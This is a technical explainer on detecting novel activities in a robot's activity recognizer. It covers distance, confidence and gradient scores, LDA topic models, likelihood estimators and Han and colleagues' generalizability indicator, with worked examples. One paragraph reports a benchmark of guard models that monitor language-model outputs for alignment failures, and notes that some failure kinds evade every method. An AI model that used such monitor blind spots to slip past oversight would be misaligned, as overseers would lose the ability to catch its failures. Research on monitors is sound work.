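Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. After training, the developer runs the training clips through the network and computes the average feature vector μ_c for each activity c. The developer also computes one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages. For a new scene with features z:

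M = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detector flags the scene if M, the squared distance to the nearest activity, is above the threshold.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, stride speed and vertical movement, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The average walk is at (5, 1), and walking is the nearest activity to both of these scenes:

- A brisk walk at (8, 1) has M = 3²/4 = 2.25.
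- A bouncing movement at (5, 3) has M = 2²/0.25 = 16.

The Mahalanobis distance ranks the bounce as more unusual than the brisk walk, even though the bounce has the smaller ordinary distance (2 versus 3), because vertical movement normally varies so little. The features in a real recognizer seldom have such simple meanings.

In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 68% for softmax confidence, 13% for ODIN and 45% for the basic Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figure fell to 4% when they also changed the input slightly, as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers of the network. With the Mahalanobis method, once someone has recorded and labeled squats, a robot's developer can add squatting as an activity by computing its average and updating Σ, without retraining the network.

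The formula treats each activity as a single cloud of points around an average. If the training clips show people walking both with and without a walking frame, the average may fall between two clusters, where there are no clips. A novel movement that lands there would be scored as a typical walk.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by comparing the scene with individual training examples. It first scales every feature vector to length 1. The novelty score is the distance from the new scene to its k-th nearest training example:

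novelty score = ‖z/‖z‖ − z_(k)/‖z_(k)‖‖

Here z_(k) is the feature vector of that example. Using, say, the tenth nearest example instead of the nearest stops a single mislabeled clip from making a strange scene look familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the cutoff by computing the same distance for every reference example, sorting the distances and choosing one by rank. With 1,000 examples and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cutoff is the 950th smallest distance.

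The detector has to store the features of the training examples and search through them. The scaling also makes feature vectors such as (2, 1) and (4, 2) identical, so this score can't detect a scene that differs from a known activity only in how strongly it activates the features.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, from the same 2016 paper as the "baseball" example, uses distances to add an "unknown" option to the classifier's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors* (Boyer, Burns and Whyne, 2021) describes the procedure and applies it to smartwatch recordings. For each activity, OpenMax averages the raw-score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances between those vectors and their average.

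For a new scene, the Weibull curve shows how extreme its distance from each activity's average is. OpenMax uses this to give each raw score a weight w_k between 0 and 1, with a lower weight for a more extreme distance, and moves the rest of the raw score to "unknown":

new s_k = w_k × s_k

s_unknown = (1 − w_1) × s_1 + … + (1 − w_K) × s_K

Suppose the raw scores are 6 for walking and 2 and 1 for two other activities, and the scene is so far from the average walk that walking gets a weight of 0.3. If the other two weights are 1, walking's raw score drops to 1.8 and the 4.2 it loses goes to "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.80, so the robot rejects the label "walking". It can also reject a label when the highest probability for a known activity is below a threshold.

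OpenMax's curve depends on the most extreme training examples, so a few badly labeled clips could make it accept too many novel activities as known ones. OpenMax also misses novel activities whose raw scores are close to the average for a known activity.

### Gradients and the sketched Lanczos score

Another approach uses the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data constrain some combinations of parameters tightly and others hardly at all. If the output for a new scene depends heavily on the poorly constrained combinations, another network that fits the training data equally well might give a different answer.

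Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, measure this with the Jacobian J(x), a table showing how much each output would change if each parameter changed slightly. They also find the k directions in parameter space that most affect the outputs on the training data and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The score is:

novelty score = ‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖²

The first term is the output's total sensitivity to the parameters, and the second is the part that lies in the directions fixed by the training data. In a network with one output and two parameters, where the training data fix only the first parameter, a scene with sensitivities of 3 and 0.1 scores 0.1² = 0.01, and one with sensitivities of 1 and 2 scores 2² = 4. The second scene scores higher despite its smaller total sensitivity because its output is more sensitive to the free parameter.

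Storing U is the main difficulty, because each direction contains as many numbers as the network has parameters. If memory can hold only three times that many numbers, only three full directions fit. Miani and colleagues find the directions with the Lanczos algorithm, which never needs the full matrix of parameter interactions. They then compress each direction with a sketch, a random transformation that approximately preserves lengths. Many more directions fit in the same memory, but the compression introduces a small error.

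The results varied widely. A network trained on pictures of clothing detected handwritten digits as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.94. A different network, trained on digits, detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.26, which is worse than guessing. An ensemble, which compares the answers of several separately trained networks, reached 0.94 on that same test. For a network with 200 million parameters, the sketched score detected eight classes left out of training with AUROCs ranging from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes.

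Under the formula, the score can't be higher than the total sensitivity, so a novel scene gets a low score if the model's output for it hardly changes when any parameter changes. This could produce a result below 0.5, but Miani and colleagues don't establish whether it happened with the clothing.

### Why uncertainty and distance are not the same as novelty

All these scores sometimes fail, which could just mean that someone needs to find a better formula. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more basic. Their argument goes roughly like this:

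1. A detector should establish whether an observation comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier trained only on known classes learns what distinguishes those classes from one another. It has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.
3. Scores based on probabilities or raw scores measure how clearly the classifier favors one known class. A familiar observation can be ambiguous, and a novel one can strongly resemble a single class.
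4. Scores based on features measure how far an observation is from the training examples in terms of what the classifier learned. A novel observation can be close to them if it differs only in ways that the classifier ignores.
5. Some errors will therefore remain whatever formula or threshold the developer uses.

A score based on uncertainty can rate a familiar activity as more novel than an unfamiliar one. The recognizer gave the walk along a gentle curve 0.5 for walking and 0.48 for turning, so the walk's novelty score, which is one minus the highest confidence, is 0.5. It gave the squat 0.82 for falling, so the squat's score is only 0.18. Any threshold low enough to flag the squat also flags the familiar walk.

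Energy could get this pair right. If the raw scores for the curved walk were 5, 4.96 and 1.8, its energy would be −5.7, compared with −3.2 for the squat. So the example counts against confidence more than against energy. But Li and colleagues found the same kind of error with several scores based on the classifier's outputs. The scores distinguished poorly between familiar photographs containing objects from more than one known class and images from unknown classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

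Distance scores can also miss the squat. Suppose the recognizer learned to identify falls by the downward movement of the torso. That is enough to distinguish them from walking and turning, so the recognizer didn't have to learn whether the person stays balanced. A squat then has almost the same features as a fall, so its Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are small. The network computes its raw scores from those features, so these also resemble the scores for a fall, and confidence and energy can't reveal the difference.

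Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of those images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. A network can also confuse unfamiliar objects with familiar ones that look different to people. A small network trained on cars and trucks labeled many dogs "truck" with the same confidence it gave real trucks.

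Li and colleagues then tested how much information the features of larger networks contain for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two on difficult datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses. It would also need unfamiliar images to train on, however.

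The most useful features also depend on what is novel. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But combinations chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. To benefit from this selection, the robot's developers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar activity to detect, such as squatting or dancing.

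The argument is strongest for scores that use only the last layer. Earlier layers may still contain a difference that the last one has dropped, and Lee and colleagues found that distances computed in earlier layers were often better at detecting unfamiliar images. Using these layers, as gradient scores also do, may therefore improve detection somewhat. But they were trained for the same task, which doesn't require them to preserve the difference between a squat and a fall.

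### Larger models and training on outliers

Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the other output-based scores. Larger models did better. On one difficult dataset, the highest raw score gave an FPR95 of 80% with ResNet-50, a widely used older network, and 45% with a much larger network pretrained on images from the internet. But features still overlapped in the larger model, and the best scores fell short of what its features allowed.

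Some of this improvement may come from pretraining on the classes later treated as unknown. Several of the best models in a wider comparison had seen images from those classes before the researchers trained them on the known ones. Similarly, a robot's recognizer pretrained on a huge range of videos that included squatting might have features that separate a squat from a fall, even though "squatting" isn't on its list of known activities.

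Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and teaches the network to give them equal probabilities for all known classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most, but not all, kinds of new class. It also lowered accuracy on known classes by more than ten percentage points under changed conditions, such as blurred images. A robot trained this way might be better at flagging squats as unfamiliar but worse at recognizing walking in dim light.

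Training an explicit "other" class had a similar limit. With keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "other", the network correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

Ensembles and related methods estimate how much the answer would vary if training had produced a different network. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data grows, even though novel things remain just as possible. The objection also applies in part to the sketched Lanczos score, which is based on parameters that the training data leave free. Combining confidence with the Mahalanobis distance helped on images of textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

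### Why an imperfect score can still help

A score can prevent harm even if it doesn't measure novelty exactly. Suppose the robot's detector had an FPR95 of 66.5% in the earlier case of 1,000 observations, 200 of them novel. It would stop the robot from acting on 67 wrong labels for novel activities, but it would also reject 40 observations of known activities, some of which the recognizer had labeled wrongly. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile for a robot that can pause or ask a question.

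Similar evidence comes from language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which look for harmful behavior in another model's output. The guard models consistently caught a larger share of failures when combined with a Mahalanobis score, with a measure of how improbable the text was, or with both. But for some kinds of failure, every method caught less than 20% of cases.

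The robot's task also differs slightly from the one that Li and colleagues pose, because it must detect labels that are likely to be wrong, and a novel activity is only one possible cause of error. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest probability separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.93. An alarm on the curved walk is therefore a reasonable warning about the label, even though it counts as a mistake in novelty detection.

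This reply works less well for confident errors, which occur mostly on novel activities that share the features of a known one. The harm depends on which known activity that is. When someone slumps against a wall, the robot will probably still bring help if the slump shares the features of a fall, but if it shares those of a slow walk, every novelty score based on those features may be low, and the robot will then stay away.

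## The generalizability indicator: measuring how well a topic model explains a scene

Han and colleagues based their generalizability indicator on a topic model rather than on a classifier's features, which can leave out movements that don't help tell the known activities apart. The topic model learns how common each kind of local movement is in those activities, whether or not it helps distinguish them. The indicator compares how probable a new scene is under the model with how probable familiar scenes are.

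Suppose a robot films someone squatting, but its topic model covers only walking, turning and falling. The software turns the video into counts of visual words and estimates how much of each known activity the video contains. It then computes how probable the words are, which is the only step that can show that the squat is new.

### Turning a video into visual words

The software starts by finding small regions of the video where something distinctive happens. *Space-Time Interest Points* describes a way to find places where the image values vary strongly in both space and time. A knee that stops bending and begins to straighten might qualify, but the edge of a table doesn't, because the image values there vary only in space.

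A vector of numbers then describes each region. For ordinary color video, Han and colleagues had the best results with space-time interest points, which they described by the directions of edges and motion around each point. For video with depth, they used a feature that combines color, distance and time. Neither method requires the robot to find the person's outline or joints, which is difficult when furniture hides part of the body or the background moves.

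No two of these vectors are exactly alike, so the software groups them with an algorithm called k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of cluster centers, assigns every training vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each cluster is one visual word, and the set of clusters is the dictionary. In Han and colleagues' tests, dictionaries of 1,500 to 2,000 words generally worked well for recognizing activities.

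For a new video, the software gives each vector the label of its nearest cluster, however far away it is. If the dictionary comes only from walking, turning and falling, a squat has no cluster of its own and might get the same label as part of a fall. The squat can then look unusual only in its mix of words, because every word comes from the existing dictionary.

The video is now a list of word counts, which doesn't record the order of the words. Han and colleagues modeled their synthetic data on real recordings that contained 112 visual words on average. With a dictionary of 1,800 words, a recording with 112 words has at least 1,688 counts of zero.

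The later steps need only word counts, so the words can come from other kinds of data. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation for Unsupervised Activity Analysis on an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, Duckworth, Alomari and colleagues used the positions of 15 body joints. Their words described relations such as a hand moving toward the head, or two relations in sequence, which preserved a little of the order. Their robot observed 287 people in a kitchen and a student common area over a week, and nobody had to cut the recordings into separate activities first.

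### Latent Dirichlet allocation for activities

The topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced mainly for text. In their version, a document mixes several topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over words. For the robot, videos replace documents and activities replace topics.

LDA defines probabilities through a story about how a video's words could arise:

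1. Draw a list of activity proportions θ, such as 10% walking, 10% turning and 80% falling, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α.
2. For each visual word, draw an activity according to those proportions.
3. Draw the visual word from that activity's own distribution, φ.

A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The generative process assigns a probability to every possible video, though it isn't meant to describe how people actually move. Because the second step happens separately for each word, one video can mix several activities.

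The distributions φ also have a Dirichlet prior, with parameters β. It keeps every word's probability above zero, even if the word never occurred with an activity in training. Suppose β is 0.01 for each word in a vocabulary of 1,600, and training assigned 5,000 occurrences of visual words to falling. A word that never occurred with falling then has a probability of 0.01/(5,000 + 16), or about two in a million. Without the prior, a single such word could give the whole video a probability of zero.

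LDA is trained without activity names. It finds groups of visual words that tend to occur together, and someone has to match each group to a name. Han and colleagues used their interpretability indicator to do this matching and to choose which trained model to keep.

To recognize the activity in a new video, the software keeps the distributions φ fixed and works out which activity could have produced each word. It can't compute the exact answer efficiently in general, so Han and colleagues used Gibbs sampling. This method gives every word an initial activity, then repeatedly goes through the words and redraws their activities one at a time. The probability of drawing activity k for word w is proportional to:

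φ_k(w) × (n_k + α_k)

Here n_k is the number of other words in the video currently assigned to activity k. The first factor favors activities in which the word is common, and the second favors activities that already account for much of the video. Once the sampler has settled down, the estimated proportion of activity k is:

θ_k = (n_k + α_k) / (N + α_1 + … + α_K)

In this formula, n_k is the number of words assigned to activity k, and N is the total number of words. Suppose the squat video has 112 words, each α is 1, and the sampler assigns 12 words to walking, 7 to turning and 93 to falling. The proportions are 13/115, 8/115 and 94/115, or about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82.

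Like softmax probabilities, these proportions always sum to 1 over the known activities, so they cannot show that an activity is none of these. Suppose a visual word is a hundred times rarer than usual under walking, turning and falling. When the sampler turns the three products above into probabilities, the factor of 100 cancels. A typical fall and a very unusual squat can therefore produce the same proportions.

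### The per-word log-likelihood

The factor of 100 does not cancel in the probability of the words themselves. To find that probability for a whole video, written P(w | M) for words w and trained model M, one averages over every possible list of proportions:

P(w | M) = ∫ p(θ | α) × ∏_n [θ_1 φ_1(w_n) + … + θ_K φ_K(w_n)] dθ

The sum in brackets is the probability of the nth word for a given list of proportions. The product multiplies these probabilities over all the words, and the integral averages the result over all possible lists, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution.

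Longer videos almost always have lower probabilities, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. Han and colleagues therefore take the natural logarithm and divide by the number of words:

per-word log-likelihood = (1/N) × log P(w | M)

This number is never above zero, and a higher value means the model explains the video better. At −6.0, the geometric mean of the per-word probabilities is exp(−6.0), or about 0.0025. A 112-word video with a total log-probability of −672 and a 224-word video with a total of −1,344 both get this value.

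Han and colleagues call this number "per-visual-word perplexity", which can mislead readers who know the usual meaning of the term. Blei and colleagues define perplexity as the exponential of minus the per-word log-likelihood, so lower is better. Per-word values of −6.0, −6.5 and −7.2 correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 403, 665 and 1,339. A perplexity of 403 means the model predicts the words as well as if it were choosing among 403 equally likely ones. With a dictionary of 1,600 words, treating every word as equally likely gives a perplexity of 1,600, so a topic model at 1,339 predicts the video only slightly better.

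The integral is hard to compute because any activity could have produced any word. With three activities and 112 words, there are about 3 × 10^53 ways to assign activities to words. Software can add the words one at a time and group the assignments by how many words each activity gets, which leaves about 250,000 combinations of counts to work through. A robot with three known activities could therefore compute the integral exactly, but with ten activities the number of combinations exceeds 10^14. *A Left-to-Right Algorithm for Likelihood Estimation in Gamma-Poisson Factor Analysis* reports that exact computation for a more general class of topic models is also feasible only for relatively small models and short documents.

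### The left-to-right estimator

Han and colleagues estimate the probability with an algorithm that Wallach, Murray and colleagues tested on text in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (2009). The algorithm puts the words in some order, estimates the probability of each word given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence.

It does this with R particles. Each particle is one guess at which activity produced each of the earlier words. The algorithm runs as follows, with the line numbers from Wallach and colleagues' version:

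- **Line 1** sets a running total, l, to zero.
- **Lines 2 and 3** move to the next word, at position n, and set its estimated probability p_n to zero.
- **Lines 4 to 7** take each particle in turn and redraw the activity of every earlier word by Gibbs sampling. Each draw takes account of the other words before position n, but not of word n itself or anything after it.
- **Line 8** uses the particle's current guesses to predict word n. It computes the share of each activity, (n_k + α_k)/(n − 1 + α_1 + … + α_K), multiplies it by φ_k(w_n), sums over the activities, and adds the result to p_n.
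- **Line 9** draws an activity for word n, now taking the word into account.
- **Lines 10 to 12** end the loop over particles, divide p_n by R to get the average prediction, and add its logarithm to l.
- **Lines 13 and 14** end the loop over words and return l as the estimate of log P(w | M).

Han and colleagues then divide l by N. The prediction in line 8 must come before the draw in line 9, or the word would help predict itself. The redrawing in lines 5 to 7 matters because later words can change the best explanation of earlier ones. A downward movement of the torso might look like part of a walk until several more follow it.

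### A worked example with four words

Suppose a model has only two activities and four visual words. Real visual words have no names, but these have some for convenience:

| Visual word | Probability in walking | Probability in falling |
|---|---|---|
| Leg swing | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Torso drop | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Arm swing | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Deep knee bend | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Someone takes a step and squats, which produces a leg swing, two torso drops and a deep knee bend. In this example, α is 1 for each activity and there are two particles.

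**Leg swing.** The leg swing is the first word, so each activity has a share of 0.5. Both particles assign it a probability of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40. Each particle then draws an activity for the word, and the probability of drawing walking is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875.

At the first torso drop, each particle redraws the activity of the leg swing, again with probability 0.875 for walking. Suppose both draw walking. The share of walking is then (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and both particles assign the torso drop a probability of 2/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.30. Each then draws an activity for the torso drop, with probability 0.78 for falling.

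To predict the second torso drop, each particle first redraws the activities of the first two words. Suppose the first particle assigns one word to walking and one to falling. The two activities then have equal shares, so the particle gives the torso drop a probability of 0.40. If the second particle assigns both words to walking, walking has a share of 3/4 and the probability is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25. The average of the two probabilities is 0.325.

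For the **deep knee bend**, the particles redraw the first three activities, but this can't affect the prediction because the knee bend has a probability of 0.05 under both activities. So p_4 is 0.05.

The estimated probability of the whole video is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.325 × 0.05 = 0.00195. Its logarithm is −6.24, and dividing by the four words gives −1.56 per word. In a model this small, one can solve the integral exactly, which gives a probability of 0.0026, or a logarithm of −1.49 per word. The estimate differs because two particles are a small sample, and another run would give a slightly different number.

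If an arm swing replaces the deep knee bend, as when someone stumbles and falls, the exact proportions of walking and falling stay the same, because an arm swing is also equally probable under both activities. But the last prediction rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the exact per-word value rises from −1.49 to −1.21, so the squat and the fall differ only in likelihood.

The example also shows why the algorithm doesn't plug a single set of estimated proportions into the formula. The proportions that best fit the step and squat are 28% walking and 72% falling, which give the four words a probability of 0.0038 rather than 0.0026. That figure is too high because the same words are used both to choose the proportions and to test them.

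### What the estimate costs and how accurate it is

To predict word n, each particle must first redraw n − 1 activities. Over N words and R particles, this adds up to:

R × N × (N − 1) / 2

The four-word example needed 2 × 4 × 3/2 = 12 of these updates. A 112-word video needs 124,320 with 20 particles, and doubling the number of words roughly quadruples the number of updates. Wallach and colleagues report that processing a 200-word document with 20 particles took 3.2 seconds on a 1 GHz processor. At that rate, the 112-word video would take about one second. A modern processor is much faster, but a busy scene can produce many more words.

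*A recursive estimate for the predictive likelihood in a topic model* (Scott and Baldridge, 2013) describes a faster method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of words and the number of topics. One can think of it as the left-to-right algorithm with a single particle that carries probabilities forward instead of random draws. In the worked example, the leg swing would count as 0.875 of a word from walking and 0.125 of a word from falling. Carrying these fractions forward gives −1.494 per word, compared with an exact value of −1.488. Scott and Baldridge found that their method gave similar answers to the left-to-right algorithm on their test examples.

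The evidence for the left-to-right algorithm's accuracy comes from text. Wallach and colleagues compared it with several other estimators on two synthetic datasets and three real datasets of newsgroup posts, medical abstracts and newspaper articles. The average document length in the real datasets ranged from 102 to 231 words, close to the length of Han and colleagues' videos, but the models had 200 topics and far larger vocabularies. The harmonic mean method, which researchers often used at the time, greatly overestimated the probability on all five datasets and was very unstable. This instability would be a serious problem for a robot, because random errors would look like differences in novelty.

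The left-to-right algorithm performed well throughout and outperformed the closest alternative, a "Chib-style" estimator, on all three real datasets. Wallach and colleagues later fixed bugs in their code for the Chib-style estimator and wrote that they had probably under-reported its performance. The correction weakens the case for preferring the left-to-right algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that algorithm's own estimates were wrong.

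Another of their tests is more relevant to novelty detection. They gradually mixed random word distributions into the correct ones, so that the model fitted the documents less and less well, and checked how far each method's estimate fell. Two simpler methods understated the fall compared with the left-to-right algorithm. A detector that used either might therefore respond too weakly to a scene that doesn't fit the model.

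### From log-likelihood to the indicator

A per-word value of −6.5 means little by itself, because the normal level depends on the dictionary, the features and the activities. Han and colleagues therefore compare it with the average for validation data, which are recordings of known activities set aside during training. Let s be the per-word log-likelihood of the new video and s_val the average over the validation videos. The generalizability indicator is:

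I_G = exp(s) / (c × exp(s_val)), or 1 if this ratio is greater than 1

The constant c must be at least 1. Suppose c is 1 and the validation average is −6.0:

- A video at −6.5 has I_G = exp(−6.5)/exp(−6.0) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.
- A video at −7.2 has I_G = exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30.
- A video at −5.5 would have a ratio of 1.65, so the cap sets I_G to 1.

An I_G of 0.61 means that the average visual word is 61% as probable as in the validation data. It is not the probability that the scene is familiar. For a video of 112 words, a log-likelihood gap of 0.5 per word adds up to 56, so the whole video is about 2 × 10^24 times less probable than a typical one of the same length. Dividing by the number of words keeps the indicator from falling to nearly zero whenever a video is slightly unusual.

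Comparing with validation data also makes the indicator largely independent of dictionary size. Suppose a developer doubles the dictionary by splitting every visual word into two equally common ones. Each word becomes half as probable, so the per-word value falls by log 2, or about 0.69, for both new and validation videos. The difference between them, and therefore I_G, stays the same. Han and colleagues saw roughly this pattern: as the dictionary grew, per-word values fell at similar rates.

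Each validation video counts equally in s_val, however many words it contains. If one video has 50 words at −5 and another has 150 words at −7, the average is −6.0. Ordinary perplexity pools all the words, so the longer video would count three times as much and the average would be −6.5. With c = 1, a new video at −6.5 would have an I_G of 0.61 under Han and colleagues' definition and 1 under the pooled version. A developer who takes s_val from standard topic-modeling software therefore needs to know which average it computes.

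The estimator's random draws also affect I_G slightly. In the four-word example, the estimate of −1.56 instead of −1.49 would make I_G about 7% too low. If a robot's decision depends on such a small difference, the robot needs to use more particles or average several runs.

### What the constant c does

Han and colleagues describe c as a way to set how novel an observation should count as being. A higher c lowers the indicator for every video that isn't still at the cap, including familiar ones:

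| Per-word log-likelihood | I_G with c = 1 | I_G with c = 1.5 | I_G with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| −6.0 (validation average) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −6.5 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| −7.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A video that scores exactly the validation average has an I_G of 1/c. With c = 2, a typical walk therefore has an I_G of only 0.5, and a slightly unusual walk that scores −6.5 has an I_G of 0.30, the same as a much stranger video with c = 1. Han and colleagues expect I_G to approach 1 when the training set is exhaustive, but under their formula typical videos can approach 1 only if c is close to 1. They generally observed values above 0.7 for known activities, which suggests that c was below about 1.4 if those videos scored close to the validation average.

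Raising c doesn't make the topic model better at separating familiar scenes from novel ones. It divides every value below the cap by the same number, so those videos stay in the same order. But with c = 1, every video that scores above the validation average gets the same value of 1, whether its scene is familiar or novel. A higher c can preserve the differences between these videos.

If the robot only compares I_G with a threshold below the cap, the developer can cancel the effect of c by dividing the threshold by the same factor. Han and colleagues' system uses I_G as a weight when it chooses an action, so the exact value matters more there. A higher c makes the robot rely less on the recognizer even in familiar scenes.

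The formula for I_G, including its constant c, doesn't account for how much familiar videos vary. Suppose two robots both use c = 1 and have a validation average of −6.0. In the first robot's home, 95% of familiar videos score above −6.1. In the second robot's home, where people move in more varied ways, 95% score above −6.9. A new video scoring −6.5 would be very unusual in the first home and ordinary in the second, but its I_G would be 0.61 in both. To accept 95% of familiar videos, the first robot needs an I_G threshold of about 0.90 and the second about 0.41, so the new video should trigger an alarm only in the first home.

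## What the experiments on the generalizability indicator found

Han and colleagues tested the generalizability indicator I_G on three datasets of filmed activities. I_G was clearly lower on average for activities missing from the training data, but among known activities it had almost no relation to how well the topic model recognized them. They did not report how often a threshold on I_G would miss a novel activity or raise a false alarm.

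### Leaving out one activity at a time

The researchers took a dataset with K activities and set aside every recording of one activity as the novel test set. They randomly chose 25% of the recordings of the other activities as the known test set. They used the remaining recordings for four rounds of training, holding out a different quarter for validation each time. They ran this procedure K times, so that each activity was the novel one once.

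The smallest dataset, Weizmann, comes from *Actions as Space-Time Shapes* (Gorelick, Blank and colleagues, 2005). It has 90 short clips of nine people, each performing ten activities such as running, bending and waving. If each clip counts as one recording, every repetition had nine novel clips, about 20 known test clips and about 61 clips for training and validation.

The KTH dataset is larger but has fewer activities. KTH's *Recognition of human actions* lists 2,391 sequences of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping. A fixed camera filmed them against plain backgrounds. The third dataset, UTK3D, contains depth as well as color data and includes activities with several steps, such as removing a box.

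As in the recognition tests, choosing recordings at random makes the known test set unusually easy. Each KTH video file contains about four sequences of the same person doing the same activity in the same setting, so one sequence could be in the training data and the next in the test. The dataset's original split avoids this by using eight people for training, eight for validation and nine others for testing. If the people in the test were absent from the training data, familiar activities would probably get lower I_G values than they did here.

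### The gap between known and novel activities

In general, I_G was above 0.7 for known activities and below 0.5 for novel ones, and it changed little with the size of the dictionary. Han and colleagues give the average gap for each dataset. If the two rough limits hold for the averages, the gaps also show roughly where those averages must lie:

| Dataset | Average gap | Possible average, known activities | Possible average, novel activities |
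|---|---|---|---|
| Weizmann | 0.69 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| KTH | 0.48 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| UTK3D | 0.36 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.50 |

A gap between averages doesn't show how much the individual values overlap. Suppose I_G on UTK3D averages 0.80 for known activities and 0.44 for novel ones, and both sets of values follow bell curves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC would be about 0.99 and the FPR95 about 3%. With the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC would be about 0.90 and the FPR95 about 44%, so the robot would accept almost half of the novel recordings as familiar.

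The dataset averages can also hide large differences between activities. When jogging is the novel activity on KTH, the training data still include walking and running, which probably produce many of the same visual words. Boxing closely resembles only the other arm movements. I_G may therefore detect boxing much more easily than jogging, but the published averages combine the two results. The jogging result would be more useful for a robot that knows falling but not squatting, because there too the new activity resembles a known one.

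### Controlling the share of familiar words

Han and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how many visual words their activities share. When a novel activity shares many words with known ones, the topic model gives those words ordinary probabilities, and I_G stays high. They found that Weizmann's activities shared the fewest motions, which would explain its large gap. The comparison alone can't confirm this, because the datasets also differ in size, number of activities and type of video.

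The researchers therefore controlled the overlap directly. They trained one topic model on bending and two-handed waving, and another on galloping sideways and jumping jacks. The first model generated familiar words and the second generated unfamiliar ones. The researchers mixed these in different proportions to make artificial recordings of 112 words each, with 50 recordings in each test set. The four activities used 906 of the dictionary's 1,800 words, and any two activities shared less than 1% of their words.

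In five simulations, I_G generally rose in a straight line as the share of familiar words increased. This supports the explanation based on shared words, but the formula for I_G should produce a curve. Suppose that c is 1, that a recording made up entirely of familiar words has an I_G of 1, and that an unfamiliar word is typically q times as probable as a familiar one. If f is the share of familiar words, then:

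I_G = q^(1 − f)

The exponent appears because I_G averages the logarithms of the word probabilities. An ordinary average of the probabilities themselves would give a straight line. How far the curve departs from a line depends on q:

| Share of familiar words | Straight line from 0.30 to 1 | Curve with q = 0.3 | Curve with q = 1/1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
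| 75% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.3, the curve stays within about 0.1 of the line, so someone could reasonably call it linear. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, q is 1/1,250 for a word that never occurred with the activity "falling", compared with a typical word. With that value, I_G drops by half when only a tenth of the words are unfamiliar.

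The reported line therefore suggests that the topic model gave unfamiliar words a fairly high probability, which would require a large β. For example, if an activity had nine training clips of 112 words each, spread evenly over about 230 visual words, β would have to be about 2 for q to be 0.3. For a squat in which a quarter of the words are unfamiliar, I_G would be 0.74 with q = 0.3 but only 0.17 with q = 1/1,250, which affects how a robot would respond. A developer who rebuilds the indicator with a different β is therefore unlikely to get the published values.

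The artificial recordings also make novelty easier to detect than it would be on a robot. The dictionary already contained words for the unfamiliar activities, and those words rarely appeared in the known activities. On a robot, the recognizer would assign parts of a squat to the nearest existing words, many of which may be common in falls. The leave-one-out tests would have the same weakness if the researchers built each dictionary from all the videos, including those of the novel activity.

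### Which dataset the artificial recordings came from

Han and colleagues write that the features and dictionary for the artificial recordings came from KTH, but KTH has no bending, sideways galloping or jumping jacks. They call the four activities "bending", "waving2", "siding" and "jacking", which closely match "bend", "wave2", "side" and "jack" in the dataset by Gorelick and colleagues.

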